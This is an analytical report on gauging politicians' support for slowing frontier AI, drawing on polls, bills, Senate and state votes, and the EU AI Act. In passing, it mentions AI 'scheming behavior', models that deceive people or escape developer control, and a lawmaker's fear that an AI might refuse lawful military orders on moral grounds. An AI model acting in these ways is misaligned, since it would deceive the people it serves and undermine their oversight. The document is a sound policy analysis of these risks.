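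Axios focused on how the respondents use AI themselves. Sixty-nine percent of the Republicans and 57% of the Democrats used it daily, and 27% of all respondents said it informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. People who use AI every day may see less reason to slow it down, or they may notice its progress sooner and worry more. Penta could find out by asking the same people about the pace of AI development.

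### Interviews and public records

Researchers can avoid low response rates by studying what politicians have already said. In 2026 the news outlet NOTUS tried to record the views of every member of Congress. Its journalist Anusha Mathur collected public statements and proposed bills, and found enough to classify 256 members as "critical" of AI, "positive" about it or "mixed". She classified nearly 70% of the Republicans among them as positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats as critical.

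These labels are weak evidence of whether a member supports slowing AI. Mathur was likely to classify a member as critical for sponsoring a bill to protect state AI laws, or for warning that AI threatened Americans' privacy. Bernie Sanders, who wants to stop data centre construction, would therefore be in the same group as a senator who wanted only privacy rules.

Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, so about 9% of Congress took part. Rep. Vince Fong, a California Republican, said that more regulation now would "stifle innovation". Rep. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, worried about the cost of data centres and about chatbots telling children dangerous things. Most of the Democrats Mathur spoke to stressed that they wanted rules to protect consumers, not to throttle technology companies. This is the closest NOTUS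 came to evidence on slowing AI, and it suggests that those members did not want to be seen as supporting a slowdown. But they knew that Mathur would publish their answers, and the few who agreed to talk may not be typical.

The emails also showed how carefully politicians manage their reputations on AI. Press aides for several Democrats objected that the label "critical" was too simple. Mathur had applied it to Rep. Dave Min of California, who had warned that failing to prepare for AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands". Min replied with a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and mentioned its dangers, and Mathur changed his label to "mixed". Changes like this removed a dozen Democrats from the critical group and lowered its share of the party's classified members by about nine points. The only Republican office that requested a change asked for the label "very positive".

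In January 2026 another researcher had used AI to do similar work for a few hundred dollars. In *What Washington Says About AGI*, one language model searched for every member's public statements on AI, and a second scored how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about human extinction and how much they focused on China. The first model found no substantial quotes from 151 members, and only about 20 members overall appeared to take AGI seriously.

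Members who take AGI seriously may still want faster AI development. Of the 21 named in the article, seven appeared to care only or mainly about beating China. The scores also depend on what members choose to say in public. A member who has said nothing may have no opinion, or may have a strong one that would be unpopular with constituents. The author checked many of the quotes and found few errors, but warned that the scores are noisy.

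Penta used public records to score 161 candidates in the primary elections of 2 June 2026 on a scale from −100 to +100. Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34. Penta labels the lower end of the scale "shut it down" in its text but "maximum regulation" in its chart. A candidate who wanted strict rules on privacy and hiring would therefore score closer to "shut it down" even if they had never proposed stopping anything.

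### An experiment on what legislators read

Researchers can also observe politicians who don't know they are being studied. In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some messages contained a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, or just described the think tank. The Schiffs recorded whether anyone clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar.

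*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) measured how legislators' offices engaged with emails about AI from a think tank. Compared with emails that only described the think tank, those with expert information raised engagement by 28% and those with stories raised it by 34%. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic and technological competition. A low response rate does not bias this comparison, because offices that ignored the email are included in the results. However, clicks measure interest rather than agreement, and an aide may have clicked instead of the legislator.

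The emails were not about the pace of AI, but the same method could be used to study it. A researcher could invite a random half of the offices to a briefing on pausing frontier AI and the rest to a briefing on speeding it up. More sign-ups for the pause briefing would show that the idea had caught legislators' attention, although some offices would sign up to prepare arguments against it.

### Questions that would cover all six kinds

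A useful survey of legislators would describe specific laws and ask how they would vote. The pollster could first explain that the questions concern only the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and then ask: "If a bill containing only this measure came to a vote this year, would you vote for it, vote against it, or are you unsure?" The measures would be:

1. Companies must publish safety plans, test their models before release and report serious incidents. They may develop new models as fast as they like.
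2. If tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control, the developer must stop work on that model until outside assessors are satisfied that it is safe.
3. The government must develop ways to inspect data centres and track advanced chips with other countries, so that they could slow AI development together later. The law does not decide whether they should.
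4. For two years, companies must limit the computing power they use to make AI more capable. The limit starts only when the United States, China and every other country with a leading developer have adopted it and can check on one another.
5. For six months, companies in this country must stop training models more capable than today's best, whatever other countries do.
6. Nobody may build AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Work on less capable AI may continue at any speed.

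Every respondent should answer all six questions, in random order. The form should also ask who is filling it in. An aide would answer each question twice, once with their own view and once with their best guess at the member's vote. A final question could ask whether the member would publicly sponsor each bill. If 40% would vote for a joint slowdown but only 10% would sponsor one, legislators may be keeping quiet about a policy they support, or may have other priorities. Researchers could later compare the answers with votes on real bills.

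Some legislators would hide their support for a pause even in a confidential poll. A list experiment can measure this hidden support. The pollster shows a random half of respondents four unrelated policies, shows the other half the same four plus a pause, and asks each person only how many they support. If the first half supports 2.0 policies on average and the second half 2.3, about 30% support a pause, yet few individuals have revealed their own view. The method needs a large sample. If the number of policies each person supports typically differs from the average by about one, the margin of error would be roughly 39 points with 50 MPs in each half, and 9 points with 1,000 aides in each half. The method would therefore be almost useless for polling MPs, but it could work with the 12,000 or so aides in Congress.

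## What members of the US Congress propose and say

Few members of Congress answer questionnaires about AI, but some have written bills that specify what companies may and may not do. Five bills from 2025 and 2026 bear most directly on frontier AI. Three would require testing, published safety plans or a way to shut models down, and each is led by a Republican and a Democrat. The other two would stop some AI work, and neither has a Republican lead sponsor.

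| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Kind of restraint | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Sen. Josh Hawley (R), Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI | 1 (disclosure and safety testing) | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote, September 2026 |
| Obernolte–Trahan | Rep. Jay Obernolte (R), Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Large developers publish safety frameworks; states lose power over AI development for three years | 1 | Introduced, no floor vote |
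| Lieu–Moran | Rep. Ted Lieu (D), Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R) | Powerful models need a "kill switch"; the government can order shutdowns | 2 (conditional pause) | Introduced, no floor vote |
| Data centre moratorium | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent), Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Building of AI data centres stops until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law | 5 (pausing without waiting for rivals) | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee, March 2026 |
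| Sanders–Casar | Sanders, Rep. Greg Casar (D) | Work on advanced AI pauses; superintelligence becomes illegal | 5 and 6 (superintelligence ban) | Introduced, September 2026 |

AI bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Three months earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no bill seemed to have "a critical mass of support".

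The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers models whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, according to CongressDocket, a website that tracks legislation. It is meant to guard against incidents such as loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which an AI system secretly works against the people overseeing it. The bill would require a plan that includes proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Governments would need such monitoring to enforce a slowdown, so the bill includes a small element of kind 3 (building the tools to slow later), whether or not its sponsors want a slowdown.

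The Obernolte–Trahan bill is harder to read as support for restraint. It would require developers to disclose whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", but it would also override state laws on AI development for three years, so companies in states with stricter rules could end up with fewer duties than before. A member might back the bill for the disclosure or for the preemption, and some Democrats and AI safety advocates dislike it because of the preemption. Trahan has said that the bill should "just be the start".

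None of the five is mainly about kind 3. The clearest support for it in Congress is Rep. Josh Gottheimer's endorsement of *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI company employees' request for tools to slow development. In the same statement, he said that America "must lead the way in AI innovation", so he presumably hopes to keep the lead while those tools are built. Rep. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspections could also become part of kind 3.

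### The Sanders–Casar bill in detail

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and published the text on 23 September.

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that a system would count as superintelligence if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary Sanders and Casar had issued on 3 September used the looser phrase "match or exceed", and also covered any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

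The sponsors seem to have narrowed the definition during those three weeks, since ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) also describes a system that "exceeds" human ability. The change matters most for models already on sale, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI president Greg Brockman said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

The pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 falls below that threshold. The pause would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which would be too small for Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme.

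The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, however long that took. A president could therefore shorten it by hiring quickly and approving minimal rules, or extend it by leaving posts empty.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before starting work and get approval before releasing the result. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies that broke it would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

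According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. This provision could reach much further than the rest of the bill, because AI models can already deceive people and a strict reading would outlaw some that are on sale. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign, and the September summary describes a much milder rule, under which the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

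The bill's pause is kind 5 because it would begin regardless of what China did. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American pause does not depend on them. On the day of the announcement, Sanders asked on X for an "immediate global PAUSE", which would be kind 4 (slowing jointly with rivals). Congress has no power to impose a global pause.

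### Why some people worried about AI did not back it

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. But he opposed the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) because its ban was permanent and applied to only one country. He was responding to the announcement, before the sponsors published the text. A later Congress could repeal a "permanent" ban, which weakens his objection to permanence, though repeal would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

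Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with "taking superintelligence seriously" but wanted a "more measured approach". He did not say which parts went too far. Three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, so he may prefer a joint slowdown to one that America starts alone.

Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to a pause at home without an international agreement. He answered that letting companies make voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a fair reply to anyone who would leave safety to the companies, but it does not address the worry about China. Bessent thought America led by three to six months, and a new cabinet department could easily take longer than that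 to staff.

Dario Amodei has said on X that he would be open to a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, a softer position than the one in his November essay. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert interviewed by Newsweek, doubts that a legal mechanism exists for an industry-wide federal pause. That is less of a problem for Congress than for a president acting alone, because Congress could create the mechanism by passing a law.

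Several employees of AI companies did endorse the bill. One was Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, who said that a ban on developing superintelligence "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future". He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, but that committed him only to kind 3.

### What congressional leaders said in September 2026

The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a pause most clearly. At a press conference on 15 September he said that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because America would "lose our edge to China". He also thought the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated. But he said of AI companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." His position rules out a pause that the government imposes on American companies alone, but leaves open whether he would support one that China also accepted.

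Republican leaders in the Senate talked more about whether a bill could pass than about the pace of AI development. John Thune, the majority leader, was working with Sen. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on a bill he called the "right approach", but he wasn't sure it would get "any traction". The two had not released the bill, but aides said it built on an earlier one about innovation and accountability. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee and was working on the same bill, said the question was whether the parties could agree. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, did not see a solution ready for a vote.

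Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing, which puts him closest to kind 1. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, held a stricter version of kind 1. She wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak.

These remarks are better evidence of which bills would reach the floor than of how many members would vote for them. Johnson largely decides what the House votes on, so a bill he dislikes can stay off the floor even if most members support it. Members can force a vote by collecting 218 signatures on a discharge petition. Republicans who signed one for an AI bill would openly defy their leader, so their signatures would be much better evidence of support than a speech.

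### Whether concern crosses party lines

Members of both parties worry about AI, but often about unrelated things. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a House subcommittee discussion in April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, feared that without early safeguards "the house is on fire" in ten years. Other members brought up pornographic fakes, government data and AI's energy use.

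John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. Someone with that concern might well want fewer limits built into AI. Another Republican, Eric Burlison of Missouri, compared a company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Counting everyone who spoke as "concerned" would therefore be a poor measure of support for slowing frontier AI.

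Members of both parties support testing and shutdown powers. The three bipartisan bills have three Republican and three Democratic lead sponsors, and Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In December, Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation.

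A pause has no such bipartisan support. The best-known members who want one are Sanders, Casar, Ocasio-Cortez and, since December, Sen. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. All are Democrats except Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, appeared at the same AI conference as Sanders in September, but he is not a member of Congress.

Slotkin's position extends support for a pause beyond the party's left wing. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she called for an immediate halt to developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China. She justified this on national security grounds, which Johnson also cites for refusing a pause. She also wants a joint committee modelled on the one Congress set up for atomic energy in 1946. Slotkin (2026) called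 that committee "the first step", so she may expect the pause to take longer.

Whitesides said that people in Washington too often present a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI altogether. He is right that testing lies between the two, but the Sanders–Casar pause does too, since Casar says it would leave most AI systems alone.

### What sponsoring a bill shows when no vote is expected

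A sponsor who expects no vote on a bill can write it for an audience outside Congress. Sanders said of the superintelligence ban that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026). He had said in March that his data centre bill was meant to slow AI's advance, while The Philadelphia Inquirer described it as "laying down a marker" (*Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*, 2026). The bill may have been meant to do both. Sanders has called for a pause so often and so strongly that there is little doubt he is sincere, but he has not had to decide how long it should last or what he would give up to pass it.

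Cosponsoring a bill is weak evidence of a member's views, because cosponsors only add their names to something another person wrote. They risk little if the bill is unlikely to pass, though opponents can still use it against them in an election. Not cosponsoring is even weaker evidence. The printed text of the data centre moratorium bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) names only Sanders as introducing it, but some of his colleagues may have liked the idea and disliked the details, or never read the bill.

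Cosponsoring a bill is much stronger evidence of support than not cosponsoring is of a lack of support. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of members would vote for a pause, that one in five of those members would cosponsor a bill for it, and that one in fifty of the others would cosponsor it for another reason, such as pleasing an ally. A member who cosponsors then has an 81% chance of supporting a pause (0.06 / 0.074). A member who doesn't still has a 26% chance (0.24 / 0.926), only slightly below the initial 30%. A short list of cosponsors is therefore poor evidence that a bill has little support.

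Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a member who wants to pass one has a good reason to find a co-sponsor from the other party and to ask for less. Lieu and Trahan might privately favour stronger limits than their bills contain, and a Republican co-sponsor might have agreed to a bill partly to prevent those stronger limits.

### After the November midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed party. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed guardrails on AI and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

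The result is weaker evidence of that than she suggests. Voters were also angry about prices, the war with Iran and corruption, as the journalist Casey Newton pointed out in a column summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). The bans or limits on data centres approved in at least 38 local jurisdictions are more direct evidence, but people may have voted for them because of their electricity bills.

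Democrats' plans for January 2027 mostly leave the pace of development alone. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports what several of them intend:

- Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, wants to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres.
- Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models and companies to be liable when their systems cause harm.
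- Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation.
- Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power to police AI companies.
- Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath.

Testing is kind 1, and the other proposals fall outside the six kinds unless El-Sayed's agency could order a company to stop. Hearings might still change members' minds, because committee chairs can demand documents that the companies have not published. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats had already asked five companies to report cases where their AI did things its designers did not intend.

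The new majority may need Republican votes to pass a bill and again to override a veto by President Trump, who opposes mandatory rules. Democrats and their allies held 47 Senate seats before the election. If they gained seven and lost none, they would have 54, six short of the 60 that most bills need and 13 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. In the House, an override takes 290 votes if all members vote. A testing bill could conceivably win enough Republican votes for an override, or leaders could attach it to a spending or defence bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, predicts that a frontier AI bill will pass in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it. A bill for a pause would need the votes of at least six Republican senators to reach a final vote, and no Republican leads such a bill.

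Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so Sanders, Casar and the others will have to reintroduce theirs and seek cosponsors again. Democrats who sign on will then know that their own leaders could bring the bill to the floor and that they might have to vote for it.

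## What legislative votes on AI bills reveal

As of early December 2026, no national or state legislature appears to have held a floor vote on pausing frontier AI or banning superintelligence. Legislators have voted for weaker measures, often by large margins, but those votes do not show that they would support a pause or a ban.

### A simple model of a vote

Political scientists often place policies and people on a line. Suppose that 0 means no restraint on frontier AI and 10 means a complete halt. Current law sits at 1, a bill requiring companies to publish safety plans sits at 3, and a pause sits at 8. Each legislator has an ideal point, the policy they would most like, and prefers whichever option is closer to it. If they vote sincerely, considering only the two options in front of them, a yes vote on the bill shows that their ideal lies above the midpoint:

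(1 + 3) / 2 = 2

Legislators at 2.5 and 9 would both vote for the weaker bill, which is at 3. They would split on a pause at 8, because the midpoint between the pause and current law, which is at 1, is 4.5. A yes vote on the pause would not prove that a member wanted one, since someone at 5 is closer to 8 than to 1. If the weaker bill had already become law, the midpoint would rise to 5.5 and that member would vote no. Passing a modest law can therefore reduce the number of votes for a later pause.

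Amendments change what a vote reveals. If the sponsor weakens a bill from 5 to 3, the midpoint falls from 3 to 2. The bill gains the votes of members between 2 and 3, and each yes vote becomes weaker evidence that a member wants restraint.

A legislator who wants strict regulation may vote against a weak bill for fear that it will relieve the pressure for a stronger one. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Democratic senators blocked a bill on the energy costs of data centres because they thought it didn't go far enough. The bill was not about frontier AI, but reading those votes as opposition to regulating data centres would get the Democrats' position backwards.

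Placing legislators on a single line also simplifies their views a good deal. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that members of Congress are "all over the map" on AI, even within their own parties. A member may want strict rules on chatbots for children but no limit on AI training.

These are the main recorded votes:

| Vote | For | Against | What a yes vote supported | Closest kind of restraint |
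|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, AI Act, March 2024 | 523 | 46 | Rules for many uses of AI, and safety duties for the most capable models | 1 (disclosure and safety testing), with some of 2 (conditional pause) |
| California Senate, SB 1047, May 2024 | 32 | 1 | Safety duties and a shutdown switch | 1 and 2 |
| California Assembly, SB 1047, August 2024 | 48 | 16 | An amended version | 1 and 2 |
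| California Senate, SB 1047, August 2024 | 30 | 9 | The Assembly's version | 1 and 2 |
| US Senate, July 2025 | 99 | 1 | Letting states keep enforcing their AI laws | None |
| Illinois Senate, SB 315, May 2026 | 52 | 5 | Published safety plans and outside audits | 1 |

### California's vetoed bill of 2024

SB 1047, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have gone further than the state laws that later took effect. Developers of powerful models would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, as Fortune (2024) reported. They would also have had to submit their models to outside testing and include a way to shut them down. The shutdown requirement is close to kind 2, though none of these requirements would have limited how fast a company could train its next model.

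Legislators who voted on SB 1047 were at least thinking about frontier AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opened with a statement in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned that losing control of AI could result in human extinction.

Sources give three different tallies for the Assembly vote. Fortune and the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported 41 to 9, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* reported 49 to 15. The final record, in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, is 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting. Assembly members may add or change votes after the count if the outcome stays the same, which probably explains the differences.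 The first tally had exactly the 41 yes votes a bill needs to pass the 80-seat Assembly, so seven members seem to have joined the yes side after the bill already had enough votes to pass.

Of the 48 who voted yes, 46 were Democrats and two, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, were Republicans. Wiener's office called the result bipartisan, which is technically true but overstates the Republican support. Loyalty to a Democratic colleague could account for many of the yes votes.

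The Senate's two votes are harder to explain with the spatial model. Between May and August the sponsor accepted amendments that weakened the bill, including one that removed a proposed state office called the Frontier Model Division (CalMatters (2024)). If senators were voting sincerely, opposition should have shrunk as the bill moved closer to existing law, but the noes rose from one to nine. By August the bill had attracted praise and criticism from national figures, so senators were probably paying more attention and hearing more from its opponents. The 32 to 1 vote in May carried little political risk because the bill was still fairly obscure, so the later vote is better evidence of what senators thought.

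A possible veto also reduces the harm a member can expect from voting yes. Suppose a member expects the bill to do 10 units of harm if it becomes law, and expects a yes vote to bring 4 units of goodwill from constituents. The member should vote no if the governor is certain to sign, but yes if the chance of a veto is above 60%, because the expected harm is then below 4 units. Nobody knew in August whether Governor Gavin Newsom would sign. He vetoed the bill on 29 September, and the legislature did not try to override him. The Assembly's 48 votes for the bill were six short of the two thirds that an override needs in each house. But California's legislature almost never overrides a governor, so the lack of an attempt is weak evidence about support for the bill.

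### The 99 to 1 vote

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus and 52 of the 53 Republicans voted to remove it.

If existing law sat at 1 and the moratorium would have moved policy to 0, a vote against the moratorium shows only that the senator's preferred policy was above 0.5. Even that may be too much to infer, because no state had yet enacted a frontier safety law, and the state laws that senators talked about protecting dealt with other issues.

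The House had passed a ten-year moratorium as part of the budget bill. Senate rules keep most non-budget matters out of such bills, so Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband grants, according to Inside Privacy. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that it would undermine state laws on child safety and privacy. She and Cruz then agreed on a five-year version. It exempted general laws on subjects such as children's online safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

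The deal collapsed within hours of the vote. According to the Congressional Record (2025), Cruz told the Senate that it "would have passed easily" and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. If he was right, a majority of senators would have restricted state AI laws for five years on the same night that 99 of them voted against doing so. "Easily" may be an exaggeration, since Cruz could have lost only three Republicans if every Democrat had opposed the deal, and Susan Collins of Maine had joined the effort to remove the moratorium entirely. Still, the deal seems to have had far more support than the final tally suggests.

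After withdrawing the compromise, Cruz proposed that the Senate remove the moratorium by voice vote, which records no names, because many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn asked for a roll call. By then the moratorium was lost, and voting to keep it would have annoyed a senator's constituents without saving it. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed it. Cruz voted to remove the provision he had written, so a vote for removal did not necessarily mean that a senator opposed the moratorium.

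Senators had several other reasons to vote yes:

- States' rights. Some Republicans thought that their states already had valuable AI laws, Axios (2025) reported.
- Children and performers. Blackburn said that states were protecting children online and entertainers' names and likenesses while Congress had failed to legislate.
- Broadband money. Sen. Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, said earlier language held $42 billion in grants "hostage". A senator from a rural state could have voted yes for that reason alone.
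- The budget bill itself. It passed the Senate later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie. Republican leaders could not afford to lose even one more vote over AI.

Party loyalty does not explain the vote well. The roll call just before this one, on Medicare, split exactly along party lines, with 47 Democrats on one side and 53 Republicans on the other. But once Cruz had given up on the moratorium, Republicans had no party position to defend, so voting with the Democrats took no courage. The lone no vote, from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, is also hard to interpret because, as PBS noted, he opposed the wider budget bill.

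Neither Cruz nor Blackburn mentioned loss of control, extinction or the pace of frontier AI in their speeches before the vote. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell celebrated the result, saying it would allow work on a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI" while protecting consumers.

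A nearly unanimous vote can't reveal much about individuals. If 30 of the 100 senators privately supported a pause and all 30 voted yes, they would make up 30 of the 99 yes votes, so learning that a senator voted yes would raise the chance that they supported a pause from 30% to 30.3%. The California Assembly's vote on SB 1047 was more informative because members were more divided. If 30% of the 64 who voted had supported a pause and all of them had voted yes, they would have made up 40% of the yes votes.

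### The three state laws

Three states had enacted frontier safety laws by September 2026. California came first with SB 53, also by Wiener, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, according to Center Forward (2026). New York followed with the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Illinois became the third when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026.

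DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the three laws are very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois also requires independent audits. All three are kind 1. Auditors in Illinois will check whether a company complies with the law, but the law doesn't limit how fast a compliant company may train its next model.

Illinois's vote on SB 315 is the best evidence from any recorded vote that politicians of both parties support kind 1. The House passed the bill unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), and the Senate passed it 52 to 5. Democrats hold 40 of the 59 Senate seats, so at least 12 Republicans must have voted yes. The Senate voted in May, two months before OpenAI disclosed its break-in at Hugging Face.

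These votes were also unusually easy to cast. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the law regulates, supported it (IAPP), and the audits do not begin until 2028. A legislator could therefore vote yes without offending the best-known companies in the field or imposing large costs soon.

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, found that the strictest state bills failed and those that became law were modest ones that "mirror industrial practice". A law that mostly requires what the leading companies already do sits very close to the status quo on the scale. The midpoint between the two is then also close to the status quo, so almost any legislator who wants any restraint at all should vote yes.

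New York's votes are harder to interpret because legislators who voted for Bores's original RAISE Act supported a different text from the one now in force. The state overhauled the act to align it with California's law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026).

Some politicians like these laws because the laws do not slow innovation. A congressional letter published by Matsui (2025), a California Democrat in the House, opposed federal preemption and praised SB 53 for protecting the public "without slowing innovation". Its signatories would presumably have voted for SB 53, but the letter gives no reason to think they would vote for a pause.

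### The European Parliament and the AI Act

The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would start at the same threshold, but the AI Act allows training to continue subject to these duties.

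The act also contains some measures of kind 2. The European Commission can restrict a model that poses a serious risk or have it withdrawn from the European market, but the developer could still build a more capable one.

Frontier models were only a small part of what members voted on. The act also bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates others, including hiring software and medical devices. A member could have voted yes to protect workers or to give businesses one set of rules across the EU. Negotiators had already settled the text with national governments, so members who wanted a stronger or weaker law had to choose between this one and more delay. The vote is good evidence that members supported regulating AI in general, but it reveals little about how fast they thought AI should develop.

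### Attempts in the US Senate in 2026

On 16 September 2026, Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. He warned that, in the worst case, recursive self-improvement could put a model beyond human control. Companies, not the government, would have decided when to use the switch, so the bill was a mild form of kind 2.

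Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked the AI "kill switch" bill by objecting to Kennedy's request for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop. There was no roll call, although The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) makes it sound like a vote. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could delay action.

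The episode shows the views of only two senators. The bill's failure doesn't mean that most of the other 98 opposed it. Their silence doesn't mean that they supported it either, since anyone who disliked the bill could let Paul take the blame for stopping it.

Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the November election.

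### Why nobody has voted on a pause

The bills in Congress that would pause frontier AI or ban superintelligence have not reached the floor. The closest equivalents have been local votes to ban or limit data centres, but a developer blocked in one place can build in another.

The lack of a vote is weak evidence of what legislators want. Party leaders may keep a pause bill from reaching a vote because it would lose, would divide their party or might pass. Members who don't want to offend either AI companies or voters worried about AI benefit from avoiding a vote.

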